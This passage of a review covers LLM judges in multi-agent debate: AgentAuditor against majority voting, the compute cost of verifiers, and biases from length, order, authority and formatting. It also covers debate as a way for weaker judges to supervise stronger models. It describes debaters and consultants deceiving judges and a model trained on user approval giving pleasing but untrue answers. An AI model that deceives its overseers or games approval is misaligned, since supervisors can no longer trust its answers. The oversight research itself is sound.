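where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the right choice becomes more probable and the wrong one less so, compared with the untrained model. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point.

The training cases include both right and wrong majorities. If the majority were wrong in all of them, the judge could do well in training by always siding with the minority. On the questions in *Minority Sentinel*, doing so would have lowered the score by 19.2 points.

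### How AgentAuditor compared with a plain judge

Yang and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the final answer in four multi-agent systems. The agents ran on small open models, and the judge normally came from the same model family. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over GSM8K, MMLU and two competition mathematics benchmarks, AMC and MATH.

| Multi-agent system | Majority vote | Plain judge | AgentAuditor |
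|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 56.3 | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| DyLan | 56.0 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPTSwarm | 56.7 | 55.7 | 59.8 |
| AgentPrune | 56.1 | 56.2 | 58.8 |

The plain judge trails the vote in three of the four systems, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, and leads by 0.1 in the fourth. AgentAuditor leads the vote by 2.7 to 3.6 points. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the plain judge led the vote by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average, and AgentAuditor's gains were the same. Because the plain judge's result changed direction between versions, it can't support a firm conclusion about plain judges. But the revised figures remove an apparent conflict with He and colleagues, whose judge also lost by about a point.

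The paper separates questions on which the majority was right from those on which only a minority was. On GSM8K, the plain judge answered 89.6% of the first group correctly and only 6.7% of the second. It was more likely to reject a right majority than to correct a wrong one, and at those rates it would beat the vote only if the minority were right in more than 60% of the cases. On AMC, the plain judge answered 72.7% of the second group correctly. The paper does not explain why this rate was more than ten times the rate on GSM8K. AgentAuditor answered 97.3% of the first group and 65.4% of the second correctly on GSM8K, and 91.7% and 81.8% on AMC.

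The revised paper adds tests on open questions of fact, which agents often disagree on and often all get wrong. The questions come from MuSiQue, which Wu and Cardie also used, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The flips below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test and judge | Correct flips | Wrong flips | *f*/*r* | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
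| MuSiQue, plain judge | 147 | 131 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MuSiQue, AgentAuditor without training | 124 | 63 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| MuSiQue, AgentAuditor with training | 186 | 80 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA, plain judge | 152 | 192 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| TriviaQA, AgentAuditor without training | 105 | 73 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| TriviaQA, AgentAuditor with training | 137 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The plain judge was better at telling right majorities from wrong ones on TriviaQA, where its ratio was lower, than on MuSiQue. It still scored 1.3 points below the vote on TriviaQA, while on MuSiQue it scored 0.7 points above it, a difference small enough to be chance. The vote was right more often on TriviaQA's disputed questions, so the judge had to distinguish right majorities from wrong ones more reliably there to beat it.

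On TriviaQA, the trained AgentAuditor made fewer correct flips than the plain judge. Its whole advantage came from making 32 wrong flips, compared with the plain judge's 192. The classifier from He et al. also gained by making fewer wrong flips.

About half of AgentAuditor's advantage over the plain judge came without training. On MuSiQue, it scored 1.9 points above the plain judge without training and 3.7 points above with training. On TriviaQA, the margins were 2.4 and 4.8 points. Yang and colleagues credit the advantage without training to the tree, which is plausible. But AgentAuditor's prompt also lists five things to check, including arithmetic, logic and whether the assumptions are reasonable, and the experiment does not test the tree and the list separately. It also does not include a plain judge that received the same training.

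When the majority vote was wrong, usually no agent had the right answer, so choosing a different agent's answer would not have helped. This was true of 83.1% of the questions that the vote got wrong on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA.

### What the two studies have in common

He and colleagues conclude that a judge must rely on something other than a language model's reading of the arguments, but Yang and colleagues got larger gains from a language model that did read them. Both results could be right because the experiments differed. In He and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o read entire debates among agents from three companies. One of those agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, is more than a year newer than GPT-4o and may have been the better model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, AgentAuditor's judge read short extracts and was about as capable as the agents.

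The two systems that beat the vote most clearly both learned from cases with known answers, so they had a chance to learn when a flip helps. Neither of the plain judges had such guidance. Both also gave their verdicts almost immediately. GPT-4o returned only an answer, and Yang and colleagues' plain judge wrote an average of 64 *tokens* (word fragments), or around 50 words, which is hardly enough to recalculate a disputed step. These experiments are therefore poor evidence against a judge that runs a check before ruling.

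Writing more doesn't help a judge that uses the extra text to solve the problem again. Yang and colleagues also had a model read the debate and work out its own answer, using 487 tokens on average. On GSM8K, this model corrected 34.7% of wrong majorities, far more than the plain judge, but it also replaced 23.1% of right majorities with wrong answers.

GPT-4o and the Llama and Qwen models in these tests date from 2024, so the measured flip rates probably don't describe a current judge. A stronger judge should make fewer wrong flips, but stronger agents leave it fewer mistakes to correct. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor's gain over the majority vote was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.8 to 1.6 with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and 0.4 to 0.7 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose vote was already right about 93% of the time. Whether newer judges gain more therefore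 depends on how much they improve relative to the agents they judge. A developer can measure this by running the judge on a few hundred past split votes with known answers and counting its flips.

### What the same computation would buy in extra votes

A judge costs computation that could have paid for more votes. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at equal cost. Their *verifier* is a model that reads one solution at a time, writes out a check and says whether the answer is correct. The system averages several checks of each solution and returns the answer with the best score. If there are *S* solutions and *V* checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost is

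*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

measured in solutions. A vote on the same solutions costs only *S*. Checks by their trained verifier could be twice as long as a solution, so checking every solution 32 times makes each one cost 65 times as much. Four solutions with 32 checks each cost the same as a vote on 260 solutions.

The researchers tested this on 128 competition problems, using Llama 3.1 8B both to solve and to verify. The verifier looked better when they ignored the computation used for checking, since it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. When both methods used the same total computation, majority voting did better. The verifier needed eight times as much computation to match it and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better.

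Majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so verification eventually did better. Verification helped most on the hardest problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. Singhi and colleagues found the same overall pattern with larger models, including QwQ-32B, which produces long chains of reasoning before it answers.

A judge that rules once on each split uses much less compute than checking every solution 32 times. Suppose its verdict is twice as long as a solution. Three agents and a judge then generate as much text as five solutions on a split question, and as much as 3.8 solutions on average if 39.1% of questions are split. This count excludes the text the judge has to read, which can be long.

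Debate takes more computation than judging. Each of He and colleagues' three agents wrote three times, so the debate had already produced nine solutions when the judge chose an answer. They compared the judge with a vote on the same debates, but not with a vote on nine independent answers. That vote could be a strong competitor, because in Choi and colleagues' experiments a vote without debate did about as well as debate or better. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question for the final decision and the plain judge used 1,762, because AgentAuditor reads only the disputed steps. Those figures exclude the agents' solutions and the training.

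Newer studies also show that repeated sampling is hard to beat for the same amount of compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) measured how much compute each method used and compared it with repeated sampling given the same amount. Two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work performed worse than repeated sampling, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a verifier that checks a solution step by step and either certifies the answer or declines to. The verifier generated an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for one solution by Qwen3-14B, so each use took about as many tokens as eight more votes. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it certified were right (87.6%). The comparable figure for a vote on repeated samples was 29 of 35 (82.9%), and two more right answers would have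 put the vote ahead.

Verification does much better where a check is easy and decisive. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained verifier on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The verifier's rate of wrong selections was 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. On GSM8K, the verifier scored 76.5% and majority voting 75.4%. When most of the sampled answers to a GSM8K question were right, majority voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%, so the verifier lost on easy questions much of what it gained on hard ones.

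A *weighted vote* is a compromise that reduces this loss. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes a version in which a verifier scores every solution and the scores serve as weights in the vote. In the price problem, suppose the solution that reaches 192 scores 0.9 and the two that reach 200 score 0.3 each. The minority answer wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If the other two score 0.5 each instead, the majority answer wins by 1.0 to 0.9. Returning the highest-scoring solution would produce 192 in both cases.

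## Whether persuasive but wrong reasoning fools the judge

A judge that overturns a correct majority has read a correct solution and rejected it. Counting these wrong flips doesn't show why they happened. The judge may have been unable to tell which solution was correct, or it may have been going to make the same mistake without reading the solutions. Here, a judge is *fooled* if it read the correct argument but chose a wrong one because of how the wrong one was presented.

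### Telling this failure from ignorance and shared mistakes

An experimenter can test whether presentation caused a wrong verdict by rewriting both arguments without changing their content. Suppose a judge picks 200 in the price problem after reading a long, confident account of why the changes cancel and a one-line calculation that gives 192. The experimenter rewrites both as plain solutions of equal length. If the judge now picks 192, the presentation had fooled it. If it still picks 200, it either shares the mistake or can't check the calculation. Asking it the question several times without a debate helps distinguish these two cases, because a judge that shares the mistake will usually answer 200 every time, while the answers of one that can't check the calculation will tend to vary.

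Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, build this test into their measurements. They separate judgment *errors*, which come from limited knowledge or reasoning, from *biases*, in which features unrelated to quality change the verdict. Their measure of bias starts from the verdicts that a judge got right:

bias sensitivity = right verdicts that turn wrong after the change / all verdicts that were right before it

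If a judge is right on 80 pairs of responses and gets 8 of those wrong when the worse response sounds more confident, its sensitivity to confidence is 10%. The measure excludes questions the judge could not answer in the first place, except those it guessed correctly.

### One false argument that a check defeats, and one that it doesn't

In the price problem, suppose the agent defending 200 writes that a rise and a fall of the same percentage are opposite operations, that opposite operations undo each other, and that every shopkeeper knows this. The argument is appealing because it works for fixed amounts, since adding 40 and then subtracting 40 restores the price. The other agent writes only that 20% of 240 is 48. A judge that multiplies 240 by 0.2 gets 48 and returns 192 however well the first argument reads, so fluent writing could mislead it only if it skipped the multiplication.

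Now suppose the question is about a particular shop whose terms state which price its discounts apply to, and the judge can't see those terms. One debater claims that discounts apply to the original price, so the final price is 240 − 40 = 200. The other claims that they apply to the current price, so the final price is 240 − 48 = 192. The second debater is right about the terms, but a calculator would confirm both calculations.

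A judge that picks 200 here is missing a fact that more careful reading would not supply. It should return "undecided". If it has to choose, it can rely only on its guess about what shops usually do and on how the two debaters sound, so a judge that lacks a relevant fact is easier to sway.

People seem to behave similarly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in conversations with language models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their first answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. In one experiment, true claims had a significant advantage when humans argued for them, but not when language models did.

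### How much each feature of the presentation matters

Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that judge models were influenced by the order of the responses, preferred longer ones and favoured models from their own family, according to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). Later studies found other influences, including appeals to authority and claims of majority support.

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 such influences on pairs of responses that people had already compared. For most, a model rewrote each pair to add the feature to the worse response and remove it from the better one. For majority support, the researchers added a statement that most people preferred the worse response. For order, they put the worse response first. A second model rechecked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped any in which the better response no longer seemed better.

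The table shows the percentage of right verdicts that turned wrong. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the net fall in accuracy over all 12 influences, in percentage points.

| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Assertive tone | Claimed majority | Order | Net fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 21.7 | 45.8 | 10.3 |
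| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 2.1 |

The net falls are much smaller than the reversal rates because some wrong verdicts also became right. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 right verdicts turned wrong, but 291 wrong ones turned right. Many of these were probably close calls that any rewording might have changed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, so the changes clearly favoured the worse response.

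The newest of these models date from 2025. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how the order of responses affected 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with human preferences, the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one position about 69% of the time.

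A judge with no average preference for either position can still change its verdicts when the order changes, because some changes may favour the first response and others the second. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted reversals. The median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder test, compared with the 25–50% that they cite from earlier studies. Order therefore seems to matter more to many judges when the right answer is harder to identify. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on the harder test. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may not describe judges that reason before giving a verdict.

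The evidence on length looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much longer a response was and whether it won (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer response more often than the shorter one, by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. Norman and colleagues found correlations of only 0.001 and 0.003 for these two models. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter response, by 12 points.

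Both results can be right if length mainly affects the verdict when the responses are otherwise hard to tell apart. Differences in quality probably decide most verdicts in MT-Bench, while Soumik's pairs gave the judge little besides length to compare. Length would then do little harm in the original price problem, where a calculation determines the answer, and more in the version with the hidden terms.

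An appeal to authority can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even without an argument. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions that named a person and the answer that person thought was right. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of the medical questions correctly without the line. A wrong answer endorsed by a first-year medical student lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and one endorsed by a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. The model also became more certain of its answers when the physician endorsed the wrong one.

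A model that misses nearly half the questions has good reason to defer to a physician, and a correct endorsement from the physician raised its accuracy by 38.1 points. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities the model gave the options, instead of letting it write out its reasoning. The models were answering questions, not judging a debate, so the result only suggests how a judge would treat a debater that claims to be an expert.

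Agreement among agents is harder to classify as a bias, because it can be real evidence. But Zhou and colleagues inserted an invented claim of agreement, and it reversed 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, compared with 3.1% for an invented citation. A transcript in which four agents repeat a mistake would put similar pressure on the judge. Feng and colleagues suggest that something like this happens when judges debate one another. They say that a forceful judge can persuade the others with a fallacy, and that the discussion comes to center on an argument made early and repeated often. They offer this as a possible explanation for less robust verdicts but did not measure it.

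The evidence that judges prefer their own style is weaker. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text tended to score their own outputs higher. Soumik had five judges compare answers by Gemini and Claude and found no consistent preference for a judge's own family, but a much stronger preference for formatting. When two responses had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings, bullet points and other markup, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, these judges chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human raters.

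Chatbots often write this way, so the preference might be for familiar text. GPT-4o doesn't fit that explanation well, since it writes similarly and scored only +0.10. Whatever the cause, a program can easily remove the formatting before the judge reads the debate.

### A confident falsehood against a plain truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested whether a persuasive tone could lead a judge to choose a false answer. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, one agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a false answer and defended it forcefully, with emotional language and no hint of doubt. A judge running on the same model as the agents read both answers in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The experiment covered five open models of 3 to 14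 billion parameters, with limits on each answer from 30 to 300 words.

One question was whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but the persuasive agent replied that they absolutely cannot, because they have a unique immune system.

The *persuasion override rate* is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna add a version that gives more weight to confident mistakes. If *cᵢ* is the judge's confidence on question *i*, it is

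(sum of *cᵢ* over the questions the judge got wrong) / (sum of *cᵢ* over all questions)

The judge's confidence, *cᵢ*, is its own rating multiplied by the probability it gave to its chosen answer. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge picks the false answer on 3 questions out of 10. If its average confidence is 0.9 when wrong and 0.6 when right, the confidence-weighted rate of false answers is 2.7 / 6.9, or 39%. With averages of 0.4 when wrong and 0.8 when right, the rate falls to 1.2 / 6.8, or 18%.

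Agarwal and Khanna show the rates only in charts, so their paper is more useful for its design than for exact figures. All five models sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Most did best when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Most also did worse on TruthfulQA questions that were not designed to be tricky. Judges were generally less confident when they were wrong, but Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, often stayed confident.

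The experiment doesn't show how many of these judges were fooled. A judge with the misconception that sharks can't get cancer would pick the false answer in any tone, and TruthfulQA consists of questions on which such misconceptions are common. Another question is about the name of an old Spanish football club, which a small model may not have learned. The forceful agent always defended the false answer, and a second run with the tones swapped would have shown how much of the override rate came from tone.

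### When an ordinary explanation is enough

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, come closer to isolating the effect. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They varied only the explanation. Some explanations were plain, some were the reasoning another model wrote while producing the answer, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows percentages averaged over the 14 judges.

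| | No explanation | Plain | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |

Plain explanations that looked relevant were enough to mislead the judges, and persuasion techniques did no better. Three models rated how rhetorical each technique's explanations were, and the ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. Judges became more likely to reject an answer if its explanation belonged to another question.

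Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to work out what changed. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers that it rejects. With *z* as the function that converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve,

*d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)  and  *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

*d′* measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and *c* measures how strict it is. The averages in the table give *d′* = 0.54 and *c* = −0.46 without an explanation, and *d′* = 0.61 and *c* = −0.84 with a plain one. With the explanation, the judges were more lenient towards every answer and about as good at telling right from wrong.

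In a debate, both sides explain themselves. If a judge assesses a right and a wrong answer separately and picks the one that seems better, the simplest form of the theory predicts that it will be right Φ(*d′*/√2) of the time, where Φ is the inverse of *z*. That gives 65% without explanations and 67% with them, so the extra leniency cancels out when both explanations are equally plausible. The leniency has its full effect when only the wrong side speaks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found this pattern with GPT-4o as the judge of claims about Covid and climate. A single adviser that was confidently wrong sharply lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Its accuracy was steadier in debates, though it depended on whether the correct debater spoke first.

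The judges in the image experiment also accepted some wrong answers to questions they could answer. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, they were right 93.2% of the time on their own. They rejected 84% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 percentage points when persuasive explanations were added. That is the clearest evidence here that presentation alone can mislead a judge, because ignorance can't explain the drop. The drop was much smaller than the 12.5 to 13.8 points on the main set, where the questions were harder.

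Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they saw an explanation, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of images. All of these tests involved images, and a judge may find it easier to check whether a text is consistent with itself than whether it matches a picture.

### Does good-looking reasoning go with right answers?

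Rewarding better-looking arguments would be harmless if they usually led to right answers. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) proposes to test this by comparing a judge's scores for the reasoning, the probabilities that the debating models gave to the words they wrote, and whether the final answer was right.

So far they have results only for essay marking. One agent, the Constructor, argues for a range of marks, and another, the Auditor, looks for faults in that argument. Both run on GPT-4o-mini. A GPT-5-mini judge scores each argument from 1 to 3 on instruction-following, justification and use of evidence. It also flags critical failures, such as invented evidence. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the models' word probabilities.

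| Judge's score for | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justification | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Use of evidence | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Total | 0.350 | 0.202 |

These correlations are weak to moderate, and probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities, such as using only the first or last part of a text, and each figure comes from the one that worked best. The probabilities were better at detecting critical failures. Using them to pick the faulty argument from a pair, one with such a failure and one without, would be right 80.4% of the time for the Constructor and 63.4% for the Auditor, compared with 50% for guessing.

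These results don't show that well-scored reasoning leads to right answers. Keramati and colleagues compared one model's confidence with another model's ratings, but have not yet reported the comparison with correct answers. A judge could give high scores to fluent arguments that agents wrote with confidence, even if all the arguments were wrong.

The flips in *Minority Sentinel* are more direct evidence. The arguments that convinced GPT-4o were more often correct, but not often enough to justify overruling the majority. In the image experiment, the judges told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with and without explanations, which suggests that the explanations gave them little useful information.

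### Which defences have measured benefits

Running the judge in both orders is the easiest defence to assess because any reversal is immediately visible. At the median reversal rates Norman and colleagues found, a program that treats reversals as undecided would set aside about 9% of the easier cases and 17% of the harder ones. Repeating the judgment in the same order does not replace this check. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias toward one position, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent when the judgment was repeated (0.992, where 1 is perfect).

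Soumik compared several defences on 400 pairs of responses from MT-Bench. In one, the judge analysed the responses step by step, scored them on five criteria, and repeated both steps with the order of the responses swapped. This raised the judge's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. Different parts of the method helped different models. Step-by-step analysis alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, and swapping the order alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4.7.

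These gains may overstate the benefit for debates, because a tie is never the right answer in a split case. Soumik's program recorded a tie whenever the judge gave different verdicts in the two orders, and people had also marked some of the pairs as ties. More ties could therefore raise the judge's agreement with people without making it any better at finding the right answer.

Telling judges to be careful has mixed results. When Cai and colleagues told ten judges to decide conservatively, the judges rejected 25% more of the wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. Having the judges answer the question first increased rejections by 13%. These are relative gains, so a judge that had rejected 30 of 100 wrong answers would reject about 38 with the conservative instruction, or 34 if it answered first. The conservative instruction improved Gemma 3 12B by 22.7 percentage points but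 made InternVL3.5 8B slightly worse.

More reasoning by the judge may help, but the evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues say reasoning models resist bias better, yet in their results Kimi K2, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had almost the same overall sensitivity as o4-mini (12.4% and 12.3%). In the image experiment, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers even when judges had to reason before ruling. Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on examples in which the worse response had the attractive features, and report that this reduced bias and largely preserved accuracy.

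The value of anonymity depends on how often the hidden label would have been informative. Suppose the physician in the medical test is right with probability *q*. With the gain and loss measured there, and if the size of the effect doesn't depend on the question, showing the label helps on average when

38.1*q* > 35.6(1 − *q*)

which is true if *q* is above about 48%. Hiding a genuine doctor's opinion would therefore usually hurt this model. A debater's claim to be a doctor is different, because a debater can make it for either answer. Removing unverified claims of expertise costs nothing that the judge could rely on.

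Verified quotations would settle the dispute about the shop's terms if the program has the terms and the quotation covers the point. Cai and colleagues tested the visual equivalent of using a genuine quotation to support a wrong conclusion. They drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer, and the box always showed the object's location accurately, even when the object was the wrong answer. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 57.5% when given an explanation alone, and 50.3% when given both an explanation and the box. A mark showing that a program has verified a quotation could have the same effect, so the judge's prompt should state that the mark confirms only the wording.

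When the dispute is over a calculation, a tool that runs it is a stronger defence, because its output doesn't depend on how either side writes. Such a tool would settle the original price problem but wouldn't help with the hidden terms. None of these experiments gave judges one, so they didn't measure how it affects how often wrong arguments persuade judges.

The judge can abstain when no tool can settle a case, but it has to recognise such cases, and its confidence is an unreliable guide. Most of Agarwal and Khanna's judges were less confident when wrong, so a confidence threshold would have caught some of their mistakes, but it would have missed many of Phi-4's. In the image experiment, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" after seeing a plausible explanation. The earlier prompt's rule to return "undecided" when no check is possible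 doesn't depend on the judge's confidence.

Defences that work against ordinary persuasive writing may fail against text designed to defeat a judge. Attacks of this kind are a separate line of research.

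## Whether debate lets a weaker judge supervise stronger models

Most of the judges discussed so far were roughly as capable as the agents whose reasoning they read. A judge that knows far less than the agents can't redo their work and may not be able to follow it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this situation, hoping that a second, equally strong system would find the weak point in a bad answer and reduce it to something the judge can check.

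### The original game

Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which one said the most useful true things. The debaters choose their own answers and can choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Later experiments usually assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other, to test whether the judge can identify the right answer.

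The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to answer every challenge consistently with everything it has already said, while its opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim is true, debaters do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how little the judge may have to do. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (about a million). Suppose a debater claims there are 82,030 and must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If it gives the true number, 43,390, it is claiming 38,640 in the upper half, which is five too many. The opponent challenges the count for the upper half, and the debater has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge can catch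 the false count by testing that number, without counting the primes.

Debate needs a last step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about how a coin landed is useless if nobody reveals the coin. The question about the shop's hidden discount terms has the same problem. The researchers also worry that people may reject a sound argument because it conflicts with what they already believe.

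Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that recognised 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then revealed three pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, so making the liar commit to one digit accounted for much of the benefit. The experiment involved no language and no human judge.

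### Why the strong systems can't simply vote

If strong systems were supervised by majority vote, the voters would be the same systems under supervision. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

The voters could also share an aim. Suppose a company trains a model on user approval, and the model learns to give answers users like. A thousand copies of it would agree on the pleasing answer, but their agreement would not be evidence that the answer is true. Giving the supervisor a vote would not help, since the copies would outnumber it.

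Debate can use the same copies, but it gives them opposite incentives. If one copy gives the pleasing answer, the other can win by exposing it. This protects better against a shared aim than against a shared error. If neither debater can see a mistake, the judge will read two arguments built on it.

A vote can still combine the verdicts of several judges. Irving and colleagues suggest this as one remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear.

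### Two experiments with hidden stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Each question was about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the program marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

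Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which they introduced in this study. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one of the two answers, and the judge can ask questions. The expert defends the wrong answer half the time and gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge can read as much as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns only to sound truthful. Everyday use of a chatbot has a similar structure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy.

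Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories but had language models write all the arguments. To make the experts more persuasive, a program generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and a program marked which quotations appeared in the story. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges in the two studies got right.

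| Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84 | 74 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78 | 80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 76 | 54 |

The advantage of debate between people is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy several months into the project, so the two conditions did not run under identical circumstances. The two-point difference with GPT-4 is not significant.

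GPT-4 may have made consultancy look safer than it is because it defended wrong answers unconvincingly. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

The judges' mistakes also suggest that skill affects consultancy and debate differently. Judges were wrong in about 25 human consultancies, and in 52% of those they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A more skilful consultant would presumably hide it better. Judges were wrong in about 24 human debates, and in 46% of those the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story. A more skilful debater should make this mistake less often, although the dishonest debater would improve too.

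Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing models of different persuasiveness. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Persuasive debaters gained more when defending the right answer than when defending a wrong one, as the claim about lying and refuting would predict.

The verified quotations were probably essential to this result. Judges were less accurate when the experts gave arguments without quotations than when they gave both, and most accurate when they gave only quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. The judge was also weaker only in that it had not read the text. In some tests, the judge and the debaters were the same model.

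### Confidence and repeated verdicts

A supervisor also needs to know when a verdict is unreliable. Michael and colleagues scored judges with the formula

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with a probability of 50% scores −1. One who is 95% sure loses only 0.07 points if right but 4.32 if wrong, before the charge for extra rounds.

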